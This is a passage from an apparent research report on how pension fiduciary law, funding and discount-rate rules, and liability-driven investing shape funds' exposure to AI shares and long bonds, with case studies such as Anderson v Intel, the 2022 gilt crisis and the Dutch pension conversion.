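The easiest step to defend is a stress test. The trustees can ask the plan's actuary what happens to the funding ratio if the real yield jumps from 2% to 6%, or if AI shares lose half their value. The test costs only fees, and courts look at whether trustees studied a risk before acting on it.

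The test may show that the plan needs no protection against higher yields. Suppose the plan holds bonds and derivatives that offset 95% of any change in the value of its liabilities. The table shows the funding ratio after a sudden change in yields if the trustees keep, trim or drop that hedge, with all other assets unchanged.

| Share of liabilities hedged | Real yield rises to 6% | Real yield falls to 1% |
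|---|---|---|
| 95% | 122% | 108% |
| 85% | 130% | 107% |
| 0% | 196% | 95% |

With the 95% hedge, the plan is better funded after the yield jumps to 6%. Its liabilities fall to about $562 million and its assets to about $684 million, so its surplus grows from $100 million to about $122 million. Cutting the hedge to 85% is therefore a bet on higher yields. The bet is small, and a board could defend it. It would gain $44 million if the yield rose to 6% and lose $16 million if the yield fell to 1%.

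The trustees would still have to explain how the bet serves members, whose pensions are fixed. The employer usually gets much of the benefit of a larger surplus through lower contributions, while members may lose if the plan falls short and the employer fails. A larger surplus makes pensions safer, but a plan that is already 110% funded needs it less. Members of a defined-contribution plan would keep the gains, so the duty of loyalty gives their trustees a better reason to act.

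The trustees should also ask whether bond prices already reflect their scenario. By the formula in the previous section, a 15% chance of a boom from year 10 adds about 0.54 percentage points to a 30-year real yield. With the US yield at about 3.0%, bond prices understate the trustees' risk only if the yield without AI would be above roughly 2.5%. A board that believes in transformative AI can therefore reasonably keep its bond holdings unchanged.

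A small tilt towards companies that would gain from an AI boom is also defensible. If the trustees move 3% of the plan's assets into such shares and the shares lose half their value, the plan loses 1.5%. Choosing the shares is harder, because an ordinary index fund already holds a lot of AI companies and faster growth could raise or lower share prices.

Larger bets would be hard to defend. If the plan held 40% of its assets in AI shares and they halved in value, its funding ratio would fall to 88%, and the trustees would have to show that it was "clearly prudent" not to diversify. Without a hedge, a one-point fall in yields would leave the plan underfunded. British trustees also face limits on betting against government bonds with derivatives, because regulations from 2005 allow derivatives only where they reduce risk or help to manage the portfolio efficiently. These rules would probably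 let trustees trim a hedge, but not take a large speculative position.

Trustees can do even less about extinction, because no change of portfolio would help if no member were alive to collect a pension. Prudent trustees will therefore plan for futures in which members survive and need their pensions, even if extinction seems quite likely.

Whatever the trustees choose, their minutes should record where the 15% came from, who advised them, which alternatives they compared, how much the position would lose if AI progress slowed, and when they would review it. British law requires trustees to take proper advice on investments from someone they reasonably believe to be qualified. If consultants' forecasts leave out transformative AI, a board will struggle to get written advice on it. This may well be a bigger obstacle than any of the duties, because the law makes trustees depend on a few firms'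 forecasts but doesn't specify what those firms must forecast.

### Intel's funds and the "meaningful benchmark"

*Anderson v Intel*, a case now before the US Supreme Court, concerns trustees who prepared for a market crash that didn't come. After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee that ran Intel's retirement plans moved a large part of some funds into hedge funds, private equity and commodities to limit losses in another crash. By the end of 2013 these made up as much as 36.71% of one fund, according to PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case*. The funds did better than share-heavy funds in bad years, then lagged behind them through a long bull market, according to Poindexter's *ERISA Meaningful Benchmark Rule* (2026). Workers first sued in 2015. A board that tilted its investments towards transformative AI could face a similar suit if the boom never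 came.

The workers compared Intel's funds with ordinary retirement funds that held mostly shares. The lower courts dismissed the case partly because those funds had different aims from Intel's. In May 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that plaintiffs who ask a court to infer a careless process from poor returns must point to funds that are "meaningfully similar". The law firm Baker Botts notes that a concurring judge stressed that this rule does not apply to plaintiffs with direct evidence of a careless process.

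Appeals courts disagree about whether a complaint must include a meaningful benchmark. The Eighth Circuit has required one since *Meiners*, and several others have followed. In *Johnson v Parker-Hannifin*, a divided Sixth Circuit held that such a benchmark can help a case but is not essential. It also found that the workers had one, because the funds they challenged copied an index strategy with a published benchmark.

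The Supreme Court heard *Anderson* on 6 October 2026 and had not ruled by early December. Several justices indicated support for requiring meaningful comparisons, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*. The Labor Department backed Intel, arguing that ERISA lets a plan choose a strategy that limits losses but earns less in a rally.

A win for Intel would make it easier for trustees to act on unusual scenarios. Members can readily compare a standard fund with its rivals, but few funds would resemble one built around transformative AI, so a complaint based on its returns alone would probably fail. According to the Congressional Research Service, the workers object that members most need the ability to sue when trustees choose "outlier" investments that nobody else holds. Intel answers that the law generally allows plans to adopt such strategies.

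### Does the fear of lawsuits stop trustees anyway?

A lawsuit can burden trustees even if they win. The Intel dispute is in its twelfth year, although the lower courts have sided with the company on the question now before the justices. Defending a case costs money, and the threat of personal liability leads fiduciaries to buy insurance. Poindexter, whose article appeared on the blog of a company that sells this insurance, expects *Anderson* to affect the price and availability of coverage more than any regulation of the past decade.

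Lawsuits also seem to influence what employers offer in 401(k) plans, the most common type of defined-contribution plan in the United States. Employers have been slow to add private equity and similar assets, largely because of litigation risk, according to *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026), an article on a hedge-fund industry site. But the fund industry has an interest in blaming lawsuits, and high fees and the difficulty of selling such assets quickly are also good reasons for caution.

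The government agrees that the risk matters. The Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Duties in Selecting Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026), published in March, proposed a safe harbour, a procedure that protects fiduciaries who follow it. Fiduciaries would consider an investment's performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. The final version reached the White House for review on 5 November. The procedure would help a board that wanted to offer, for example, a fund of private AI companies. It would help less with a decision to hold fewer long bonds because of a forecast, since the six factors concern a particular fund's merits.

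Two facts count against a strong chilling effect. Corporate defined-benefit plans have owned private equity and hedge funds for decades under the same section 404, so its wording can't be keeping unusual assets out. Their members also find it harder to sue. In *Thole v U.S. Bank* (2020), the Supreme Court held that retirees in a defined-benefit plan could not sue over alleged mismanagement, because they would receive the same monthly pension whether they won or lost. The Labor Department can still bring a case.

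Union plans have also defended unusual portfolios successfully. In 2025 the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, threw out a challenge to a union plan's emphasis on private equity. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to revive a case about allegedly risky investments by a Teamsters fund, according to Law360's *Winston R. Anderson, et al., Petitioners v. Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee*, a running list of related news.

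Trustees still have a legal incentive to do what other plans do. Those who depart from common practice run a small risk of being sued, while those who ignore transformative AI run almost none, because *Dudenhoeffer* protects reliance on market prices and a complainant would struggle to find a plan that had acted differently. Other plans currently hold index funds with large stakes in AI companies and, if they are defined-benefit plans, long bonds. Fiduciary law therefore neither prevents nor requires AI exposure, but it does make existing practice harder to change.

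Fiduciary law probably has only a small effect on real yields. Members sue most often over defined-contribution plans, which hold mainly shares. The defined-benefit plans that buy long bonds to match the pensions they have promised face fewer suits, and their trustees have other reasons to hold the bonds.

### Whose interests may a public fund consider?

Trustees can breach their duties because of their motives even when their process is sound. In *Spence v American Airlines*, a pilot complained that the airline's 401(k) plan let the asset manager BlackRock pursue climate and other social goals when it voted the plan's shares. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, found that the plan's fiduciaries had breached their duty of loyalty by letting the interests of the company and BlackRock influence their decisions. He found no breach of prudence, because they had followed usual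 industry practice. In September he awarded no damages, because the members had not proved a loss, but ordered changes in how the plan was run.

The ruling on prudence supports the view that fiduciaries are safest when they do what others do. The ruling on loyalty would matter to a board that bought or sold AI shares to influence how companies develop the technology. Selling a developer's shares because the board expects a crash is a financial decision, but selling them to slow dangerous research looks much more like Scargill's refusal to invest in coal's competitors, unless the board can show that slower development would benefit members financially.

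Lawyers dispute whether trustees of state and local plans may consider anyone's interests other than the members'. Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff defend the traditional position in a 2020 *Stanford Law Review* article, arguing that a trustee may use environmental or social information to improve a portfolio's risk and return, but not to benefit outsiders. Public employees earned their pensions as part of their pay, and a board that could weigh everyone's interests would be hard to hold to account and easy for politicians to exploit.

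Paul Rose argued in 2018 that public funds should aim to maximise the wealth of the public as a whole. Taxpayers make up the shortfall when a state plan's investments do badly, so they have more at stake than members whose pensions are guaranteed. But the guarantee has limits. Detroit's 2014 bankruptcy settlement cut most retired city workers' pensions by 4.5% and ended their cost-of-living increases.

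Whether a pension board serves the public or only its members could affect a decision about AI. Suppose a state expects automation to reduce its income tax revenue from wages. A board that serves the public might buy more AI shares, which would gain value when the state's budget came under strain. A board that serves only members could make nearly the same purchase, because their pensions depend on the state's ability to contribute. But only the first board could support a new data centre that promised local jobs and a below-market return. Neither board has a legal reason to leave transformative AI out of its forecasts.

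### What supervisors ask about AI

On 22 October 2026, the UK Pensions Regulator published guidance for trustees on AI in their investments. According to Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026), the regulator warned of "hidden exposure" to concentration risk, the danger of relying too heavily on one source of return. A scheme may own AI shares through an index fund, lend to data centres through a private credit fund and hold property let to technology companies. Each holding could look modest on its own, but they could all lose value together.

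According to Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*, the regulator expects trustees to add up direct and indirect AI exposure across the whole portfolio and test it under "severe but plausible" market stress. Trustees should also check whether diversification would still work in a downturn, question their advisers and managers about market developments, and act in proportion to the scheme's circumstances. Trustees who followed this advice would at least learn how much AI exposure they have, which many American trustees apparently don't know.

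When it announced the guidance, the regulator mentioned opportunities as well as risks, but not rapid economic growth or rising interest rates. The tests it described are for a fall in the value of AI investments. That concern is sensible, but the guidance mildly discourages AI exposure and may lead some schemes to reduce their AI holdings. Trustees could use the same exercise to examine an AI boom that sent real yields to 6%, though an adviser might reasonably doubt that 30% growth counts as "plausible".

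The regulator's other 2026 publications on AI concern schemes' own use of the technology. In May it set out expectations for the responsible use of AI in workplace pensions, including protecting members from fraud and bias. A week after the investment guidance, it published seven principles for trustees and scheme managers who use AI.

The Bank of England also focuses on the risks. Its current exercise on private markets tests how a severe global downturn would spread through the financial system, and includes a scenario in which AI valuations fall and the technology's development is held back. Officials have discussed making AI turmoil the subject of the next exercise but have not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Their concerns include a share bubble, cyberattacks and trading agents that all react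 the same way. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, thinks AI could raise Britain's slow growth, but says "everybody's priced to be a winner" and warns that investors may be overestimating the returns.

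## What does liability-driven investing do when interest rates might rise sharply?

Liability-driven investing (LDI) means holding bonds and interest-rate derivatives so that a pension plan's assets rise and fall with the value of the pensions it owes. A plan that does this well keeps almost the same funding ratio when yields jump, so its trustees gain little by forecasting the jump. Funding rules encourage LDI, and plans that use it buy long bonds without considering whether yields are too low given the possibility of transformative AI. The effect on prices depends on how much this buying moves yields and on what the plans do if yields rise fast.

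### The yield that sets the size of a promise

The size of a plan's liabilities depends heavily on the discount rate it uses. A payment of $100 due in 18 years is worth $59 today at 3% but $30 at 7%.

US companies use yields on corporate bonds rated AA, the second-highest credit grade, to value pensions in their accounts. British schemes mostly start from yields on government bonds (gilts), especially inflation-linked ones. Since 2007, Dutch funds have used the rates on interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange a fixed rate of interest for a variable one. GlobalCapital's *Pour one out for Bunds as Dutch pension funds serve southern comfort* traces Dutch funds' dominance of the market for very long euro bonds and swaps to that change. According to ING CDC Pensioenfonds' *Interest rates Q2 2026* (2026), the 30-year swap rate matters more to the fund than any other interest rate, and it stood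 at 3.08% in the middle of 2026. Whether the fund can raise pensions depends partly on its funding ratio on 30 September.

American state and local plans may discount their liabilities at the return they expect on their investments, often close to 7%. A plan that moves money from bonds to shares can then justify a higher rate and report smaller liabilities, so the rule discourages plans from matching their liabilities with bonds. These plans hold far more money than private-sector defined-benefit plans, so regulation gives the managers of much American defined-benefit money little reason to hold long bonds.

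AI companies' borrowing now affects the discount rate that US companies use to value their pension liabilities. The insurer and asset manager MetLife calculates that companies with a lot of AI-related debt make up more than a third of the Bloomberg index of AA corporate bonds, and that three of the index's ten largest issuers operate giant data centres. If lenders come to doubt these companies, the yields on their bonds rise, which raises the discount rate and shrinks pension liabilities. If the rating agencies then downgrade the companies, their bonds leave the AA group. The remaining bonds would probably yield less on average, and liabilities would grow again.

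In June 2012, a round of bank downgrades similarly removed BNP Paribas and JPMorgan Chase from the index. The two had made up 22% of its value. MetLife sells bond management to pension plans, so it benefits if they worry about this concentration, but the concentration is documented. A US corporate plan that wants to match its reported liabilities closely has to lend to AI companies. The accounting rule pushes AI exposure into portfolios, but only as debt, which would earn its owner nothing extra in a boom.

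### Why funding rules reward a match

A simple formula shows why plans buy the assets that set their discount rate. Suppose a plan owes L in T years, and the supervisor tells it to discount at the rate R. Its surplus is

F = A − L/(1+R)ᵀ

where A is the value of its assets. When R falls, the liability grows. To keep F steady, the plan needs assets that gain when R falls, and the surest choice is the very bond or swap whose yield determines R. Greenwood and Vissing-Jorgensen (2018), in *The Impact of Pensions and Insurance on Global Yield Curves*, compare this to tracking error, with the official discount rate in the role of the benchmark.

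The discount rate rule can change which assets a plan regards as safe. In December 2011, Danish regulators loosened the link between the discount rate and Danish government bond yields. Although the payments on the bonds had not changed, a pension executive told the newspaper *Børsen* that the bonds had gone from "gold-plated" to risky, and that the company had sold all it could.

For example, a plan might have assets and liabilities of 100 each and a liability duration of 18. It might hedge 90% of its liabilities, so that its bonds and swaps offset 90% of any change in the liabilities' value, or only 30%. If yields change by x percentage points, the liabilities become 100 × e^(−0.18x). The table holds the value of the plan's other assets constant.

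| Change in yields | Liabilities | Assets, 90% hedged | Funding ratio | Assets, 30% hedged | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up two points | 69.8 | 72.8 | 104% | 90.9 | 130% |
| Down one point | 119.7 | 117.8 | 98% | 105.9 | 88% |

Changes in yields barely affect the funding ratio of the plan with the 90% hedge. The plan with the 30% hedge is betting on higher yields, and the rules treat its gains and losses unequally. If its funding ratio rises to 130%, the employer may pay lower contributions. If the ratio falls to 88%, supervisors expect a recovery plan, and under the Pensions Act 2004 British regulators can intervene in a scheme that looks unlikely to meet its promises. Trustees who hedge less because they think transformative AI will push yields up therefore risk a visible penalty if AI arrives late, in return for a gain that their members may not share.

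Dutch funds experienced the first row's scenario at the end of 2025. Their investments lost €11 billion in the fourth quarter, mostly because rising rates reduced the value of bonds and swaps, but their liabilities fell by €37 billion, according to the Dutch central bank, DNB (2026). The combined funding ratio rose from about 126% to 129%, so the funds as a group were better able to pay pensions despite their losses. Over the whole year, IPE reported, Dutch funds' investments returned −2.9% while world shares gained 7.2% in euros, and the five worst performers all had hedges above 83%.

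Pension plans also kept matching their liabilities when yields had much more room to rise than to fall. When 10-year gilts yielded about 1.2%, Klement argued in *"Idiocy of the masses" or "masses of idiots"?* that a plan could improve its funding by dropping long bonds, and observed that hardly any institution did so. He thought this was partly because a plan can expect a central bank rescue if all the others fail with it. The Bank of England did rescue schemes in 2022, but their problem was a shortage of cash, since higher yields had improved their funding.

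### Hedging with borrowed money

Few plans in deficit want to put all their money into bonds, because shares offer a better chance of closing the gap. Swaps and repo let them hedge and own shares at the same time.

In a swap, the plan receives a fixed rate and pays a variable one, putting up little money at the start. If it agrees to receive 3% a year on €100 million for 30 years, and the fixed rate on new swaps later rises to 4%, its contract is worth about minus €17 million and it must hand over collateral of that value. In a repo, the plan sells a bond and promises to buy it back at a slightly higher price. This is in effect a loan secured on the bond, and the plan can use the cash to buy another. When the price of the bond securing the loan falls, the lender asks for more collateral.

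The plan in the table could build its 90% hedge by putting 45 into an LDI fund, which borrows another 45 and buys bonds worth 90. The remaining 55 goes into shares. If yields rise by two points, the bonds fall to 62.8 and the fund still owes 45, leaving it with 17.8 of capital. Its bonds are now worth 3.5 times its capital, up from twice. To get back to two, the fund needs 13.6 in cash from the plan. Without that, it has to sell bonds worth 27.2, nearly half of its holdings. The plan as a whole is still better funded than before, at 104%.

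### How one group of buyers can move a yield

In the standard theory behind the Ramsey rule, a long-term yield reflects how much people value future money, regardless of who buys the bonds. An older, less formal view holds that some investors stick to a maturity they want, called their preferred habitat, as pension funds do with long bonds. Traders could profit from any large gap between the 29-year and 30-year yields, which rules out an extreme version of this view, where the 30-year yield depends only on pension funds and the supply of 30-year bonds.

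Vayanos and Vila (2021), in *A Preferred-Habitat Model of the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, combine the two views. Some investors in their model prefer certain maturities. Arbitrageurs trade across all maturities, buying what the others don't want and selling what they want most, but they dislike risk and charge for bearing it. In a simplified form, the extra return they require on a bond with duration D is

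a × σ² × D × (X₁D₁ + X₂D₂ + …)

where a is their aversion to risk, σ² is how much the short-term interest rate tends to vary, and each X is the amount they hold of a bond with the matching D. The bracket adds up all the interest-rate risk on their books.

Suppose pension funds buy 30-year bonds from arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs then hold less interest-rate risk, so they require less extra return on every bond. The 10-year yield falls too, although no pension fund bought a 10-year bond. If the short-term rate is the only risk, the pattern of yield changes across maturities doesn't depend on which maturity the funds bought. If the funds' demand is also unpredictable, the effect is more concentrated around the maturity they bought.

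As in the toy market described earlier, pension demand changes only the reward for bearing risk, so long yields still reflect an AI boom that the arbitrageurs expect. But AI could also make future interest rates harder to predict, which would raise σ² and make each pension purchase move yields further. Where pension funds want more long bonds than governments have issued, arbitrageurs have to sell short, and the bracket is negative. Greater uncertainty would then push long yields down, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that faster growth raises them.

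### What happened when the rules changed

*Price Pressure in the Government Bond Market* (Greenwood and Vayanos, 2010) describes British pension reforms and the gilt purchases that followed. After a large company pension fund collapsed in the early 1990s, Parliament set minimum funding requirements in 1995, which the government dropped in the early 2000s. The Pensions Act 2004 then created a fund to rescue the pension schemes of bankrupt employers, a regulator to monitor the gap between schemes' assets and liabilities, and penalties for underfunded schemes. In 2005 and 2006, pension funds bought about £11 billion of inflation-linked and long-dated gilts and used swaps to add as much as £50 billion of interest-rate exposure. The government's net issuance of such gilts was about £73 billion over roughly the same period.

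Long real yields fell far below their historical average of about 3%. In January 2006, the inflation-linked gilt due in 2035 yielded 0.72% and the one due in 2055 yielded 0.48%. The 2035 gilt yielded 0.49 percentage points less than the one due in 2016, and the gap widened to 0.68 points by December. The government responded by selling bonds with maturities of up to 50 years, and long-dated and inflation-linked gilts rose from 36% of its sales in 2003–04 to 68% in 2006–07.

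Under the standard theory, the fall in British yields meant that investors expected people to be much poorer 20 or 30 years later, which Greenwood and Vayanos find hard to believe. Anyone who had used the method of Chow and colleagues to infer growth forecasts from those yields would have mistaken the effect of a change in pension law for pessimism about growth. However, the study does not isolate the effect of the law. It has no comparison country, and the gap between yields on the 2035 and 2016 gilts had already turned negative in October 2003, before the Act, although funds may have been preparing for it.

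Greenwood and Vissing-Jorgensen looked for the same effect in 26 countries between 2009 and 2016. They measured how much more a government's 30-year bond yielded than its 10-year bond, and compared this with the size of its pension and insurance sector. An extra 150% of GDP in pension and insurance assets went with a gap 33 basis points narrower. Extra government debt went with a wider gap, by a similar amount for each point of GDP. A comparison of this kind can't establish cause, because something else, such as an ageing population, might produce both large pension funds and low long-term yields. (The result survived a control for median age.)

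One study measured how yields changed from the day before to the day after each of six announcements by regulators in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands of a change to the official discount rate.

| Announcement | Change to the discount rate | Move over two days, in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, October 2008 | Added part of the yield on mortgage bonds | Mortgage bonds' extra yield over swaps fell by 37 |
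| Denmark, December 2011 | Averaged the gap between Danish and German yields over 250 days | Danish 10-year yield rose by 17 relative to Germany's |
| Sweden, June 2012 | Set a minimum | Swedish yields at 10 years and beyond rose by almost 30 |
| Denmark, June 2012 | Replaced market rates beyond 20 years with a formula | Euro 30-year swap rate rose by 26 and the 10-year rate by 17 |
| Netherlands, July 2012 | Adopted a similar formula | Dutch 30-year yield rose by 15 relative to the 10-year yield |
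| Sweden, February 2013 | Promised a similar formula | The gap between 20-year and 10-year yields moved by 7 |

Each announcement left promised pensions unchanged, so the moves come from the rules. This makes the evidence stronger than the comparison between countries. But regulators acted because yields had just fallen a long way, so some of the rise may have been a rebound that was coming anyway. Two days is also too short to show whether an effect lasts. And Denmark's pension and insurance assets were about three times its GDP, so a similar reform would probably do less in a country with a smaller sector.

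### The Dutch conversion as a live test

The Dutch move from defined-benefit to defined-contribution pensions is a much larger change in demand. Under the new contracts, younger members will hold more shares and have less protection against falling rates, while pensioners will still hold bonds and swaps, mostly of shorter maturity. *New pension contract* (2025), from the Dutch central bank (DNB), estimates that funds would cut their holdings of bonds and swaps of 25 years or longer by €100–150 billion. Governments and similar borrowers had about €900 billion of such bonds outstanding, and the net position in swaps was more than €300 billion, so the cut is roughly a tenth of the market. The trades equal more than a month of normal activity in swaps, but funds are converting in waves and would get up to a year to adjust.

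Preferred-habitat theory predicts that the 30-year rate will rise relative to the 10-year rate, and traders acted on that prediction early. According to ING, the gap widened by about 5 basis points on 20 May 2025, when the Dutch parliament passed a measure related to the reform, and by about 2 on 2 October, when the health-care workers' fund PFZW said it was confident of converting on time.

When the first large wave of Dutch pension funds converted on 1 January 2026, the gap narrowed. IFR's *Popular derivatives bet stumbles as Dutch pension shift begins* (2026) described the event as "more of a whimper". Pension funds that traded in January paid much less than they had feared, IPE reported, and replaced swaps of 30 to 50 years with swaps of 10 to 30 years. In March, the hedge funds that had bet on a wider gap took losses and closed their positions, which narrowed the gap again.

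The long-term effect appears to have come before the conversion. ING's strategists took the widening of the gap in the second half of 2025 and subtracted what movements in shorter euro rates and American rates would predict. They attribute the remaining 10 to 20 basis points to the reform. This is a rough estimate, because the remainder could include other effects, such as that of the extra borrowing by European governments, which DNB also mentions.

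A bigger wave is due on 1 January 2027, covering more than €900 billion, compared with about €600 billion a year earlier. It will include 37 funds (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch pensions could rise by up to 25% for 2 million retirees*), among them ABP, the country's largest (NL Times, 2026, *Dutch fund ABP wins approval to switch to new pension system*). ING expects another 10 to 20 basis points. Hedge funds had started to bet on a wider gap again by late November (Becker, 2026, *Euro steepeners stage comeback as Dutch pension flows near*). If the gap widens over the next few months without a similar move in dollar rates, the case for the theory will be stronger.

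### Five trading days in September 2022

British schemes had more than £1 trillion in LDI strategies in 2022. Most of it was in accounts that managers ran for a single scheme, but 10% to 15% was in pooled funds, which many small schemes share. *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues, 2023) measured the borrowing using the Bank of England's records of individual trades. Just before the crisis, LDI funds and pension schemes owed £205 billion through repo and had net positions of £167 billion in interest-rate swaps and £57 billion in inflation swaps. More than 70% of the repo was secured on inflation-linked gilts, whose prices were particularly sensitive to long-term rates.

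Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, described what followed in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee (Cunliffe, 2022). On Thursday 22 September, the Bank announced its latest interest rate decision, and long-term gilt yields rose by about 20 basis points. On Friday, the government announced a package of tax cuts. Sterling fell by around 4% against the dollar, long-term yields rose by another 30 basis points, and LDI managers began telling the Bank that they would be in difficulty if the moves persisted.

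On Monday the 30-year yield rose by about 50 basis points. Managers said they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long gilts quickly, in a market where about £12 billion traded each day. Yields fell by 20 points early on Tuesday, which might have allowed a calmer sale, but by the evening they had risen by 67 points from their morning level. Several managers told the Bank that many of their funds were about to owe more than they owned and would probably have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to those funds would then take and sell the gilts they held as collateral, which would push yields up again.

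The 30-year gilt yield had risen by 1.3 percentage points in three trading days, three times as much as in any comparable period on record, according to *Financial stability buy/sell tools* (Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2023). Bank staff worked overnight on a plan, and late on Wednesday morning the Bank announced that it would buy long gilts. The yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. The Bank spent £19.3 billion over 13 working days, paying prices low enough that only distressed sellers were likely to accept them, and had sold all the gilts by 12 January 2023.

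Henning and colleagues estimate that the funds faced about £66 billion in collateral calls between the tax announcement and the Bank's intervention, 80% of it related to repo. The funds managed to sell only about £6 billion of gilts in that interval, then sold £37 billion while the Bank was buying, once managers knew how much cash their clients could send. Schemes also sold around £10 billion of corporate bonds to raise money, so the pressure spread beyond gilts. In *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis*, Pinter (2023) found that firms with larger repo and swap positions sold more gilts.

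Officials and researchers disagree about what caused the 2022 LDI crisis. In *Risks from leverage*, Sarah Breeden (2022) of the Bank of England blamed badly managed borrowing. She stressed that pooled funds normally gave clients a week or two to send more cash, which was far too long when yields were moving by half a point a day. In *What caused the LDI crisis?*, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker (2024) instead blame the separation between LDI funds and their pension schemes. They point out that the funds' debt was at most 15% to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and schemes.

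In one example, a pension scheme has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If it borrows £50 itself, a 20% fall in gilt prices leaves it with £120 of gilts against £50 of debt. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund that borrows £120, the same fall wipes out the fund, even though the scheme has £70 in cash elsewhere. Trustees may need days to approve a transfer, but the fund needs the cash within hours. On this account, the underlying problem is slow transfers, so speeding them up would do more good than limiting how much LDI funds borrow.

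To separate forced selling from the effect of the tax cuts, Pinter and colleagues compared gilts that LDI funds held heavily with gilts of similar maturity that the funds held lightly, since both should have responded to the budget in the same way. The heavily held gilts fell by about 7% more at the worst point, which the researchers estimate was roughly half the total fall. They also estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in a 20-year yield lowers the price by about 20%, so a 7% fall corresponds to a yield rise of about 35 basis points. Their working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), gives a discount of around 10%, or 50 basis points. Both figures may be too low, because forced selling probably also lowered the prices of lightly held gilts.

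### Would a rise driven by AI start slowly and then run away?

If AI news persuades investors that growth is about to speed up, and yields start to climb by about a tenth of a percentage point a month, hedged plans would have no reason to sell bonds. Many corporate plans have a written schedule for moving from shares into bonds as their funding ratio improves, and higher yields improve that ratio for any plan that is not fully hedged. Some plans would therefore buy bonds, which would limit the rise in yields.

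The evidence for this first stage is mixed. The OECD estimates that US pension funds either ignore a rise in yields or buy more bonds, which might dampen the rise, but that pension funds and insurers in the euro area sell, which would speed it up even without collateral calls. One reason they sell is that the duration of their liabilities falls as yields rise, so they need fewer long bonds to match it. For example, if a fund owes equal sums in 10 and 30 years, its liabilities have a duration of 18 when yields are 2% but only about 16 when yields are 4%, because the later payment loses more of its value.

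An LDI fund can fail if yields rise faster than it can get cash to meet collateral calls. The fund in the earlier example, with capital equal to half its bonds, would lose all its capital if yields rose by about 3.9 percentage points before it got any cash. A fund like the one in Pinter and colleagues' example, which borrowed £120 against £30 of capital, would lose all its capital after a rise of 1.2 points at the same duration. British rules now require a larger cushion. Breeden's *The building blocks of resilience* sets out the framework that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended after the crisis, under which LDI funds must be able to withstand a rise in gilt yields of at least about 2.5 points.

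A sudden jump in real yields from 2% to 6%, the boom scenario used earlier for bond prices, would exhaust even that cushion. AI news seems unlikely to cause such a jump within a few days. The model releases that Andrews and Farboodi examined coincided with falls in yields of around a tenth of a point over several weeks. A four-point rise over a year would give trustees time to move money, and their funding ratios would improve meanwhile. However, they might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If AI shares had risen most, plans that started with a lot of them could end up selling AI exposure to support bond holdings that had lost value in the AI boom.

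Fear of an AI boom could also raise yields during another shock. In 2022 the budget caused only part of the rise in yields, and forced sales caused the rest. An AI announcement that added half a percentage point during a fiscal scare could set off forced sales again. A central bank would then probably buy bonds, and for a while long yields would be a poor guide to investors' views of AI. The Bank's purchases in 2022 lasted less than three weeks, and Cunliffe stressed that they were meant only to remove the effect of the forced sales, not to cap yields.

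In Britain, where leveraged hedging is common, a slow rise in yields could become a runaway one, but only if markets repriced very quickly. In the United States, private plans hold too small a share of Treasuries for their collateral calls alone to have the same effect. In either country, any amplification would make an AI boom more visible in yields for a time. If funding rules make the boom harder to see in yields, they do so in the years before it.

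### How many basis points can rule-driven buying explain?

The estimated effects on yields are tenths of a percentage point. Changes in discount rules moved yields by 7 to 37 basis points, and ING estimates 10 to 20 basis points for the 2026 Dutch wave. In the comparison between countries, a very large difference in the size of the pension sector is associated with a 33 basis point difference in yields. By the formula used earlier for the yield gap, a distortion of 10 basis points in a 30-year yield would hide about a 3% chance that the boom begins in year 10, and a distortion of 50 basis points would hide about a 14% chance.

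The true figure could be larger, because most of these estimates measure only the gap between 30-year and 10-year yields, which understates the total effect if pension buying lowers both. In Denmark in June 2012, the 30-year swap rate rose by 26 basis points while the gap widened by only 9. If the same proportion held across countries, the 33 points would correspond to almost one percentage point on the 30-year yield. One announcement is too little evidence to rely on that calculation, but it shows that the effect could exceed 33 points. The British inversion of 68 points in 2006 is also larger than the other estimates, though it includes the effect of anything else that was depressing long yields.

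For the US real yield, where Chow and colleagues started, an effect of something like 10 to 30 basis points seems more likely than a whole point. The international comparison counts insurers and defined-contribution plans as well as the defined-benefit plans that funding rules bind. Many plans would also match their liabilities without any rule, because a promise to pay pensions in 2055 is safest when backed by a bond that pays in 2055. Greenwood and Vissing-Jorgensen think the effects are narrower in the United States than in Europe, which they link to the rule that lets public plans discount at their expected return.

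If transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving, the 30-year real yield was at most half a percentage point below the level that probability implies, and pension rules could account for a good part of the gap. If the chance is 50%, the gap is 1.3 to 2.1 points, and a possible 30-basis-point effect from pension rules would explain less than a quarter of it, even at the low end.

Pension plans' demand for long bonds is shrinking. When a company closes its defined-benefit plan to new members, the existing members grow older, their pensions fall due sooner and the plan needs shorter bonds each year. Insurers that take over closed plans still need long bonds, so part of the demand moves to them. Higher yields also reduce demand. For the example fund that owes equal sums in 10 and 30 years, a rise in yields from 2% to 4% cuts the value of its promises by 29% and also shortens their duration.

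Funds without pension liabilities also want fewer government bonds. *An Invidious Choice?* (Fraser Jenkins, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the manager of Norway's sovereign fund proposed cutting government bonds from 70% to 50% of the fund's bond benchmark. Fraser Jenkins, a strategist at the asset manager AllianceBernstein, expects the shift to defined-contribution pensions to help push yields up over the long run. He considers it naive to expect AI to bring abundance, and thinks distrust of government finances explains the recent rise in yields at least as well as hopes of growth do.

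## Do benchmarks keep AI out of portfolios or force it in?

Benchmarks make pension funds own shares in listed AI companies, and the holdings grow as the companies do. They also keep most funds away from private AI laboratories and large bets against long-term bonds. How much a benchmark constrains a fund depends on whether the person making the investment can also change the benchmark.

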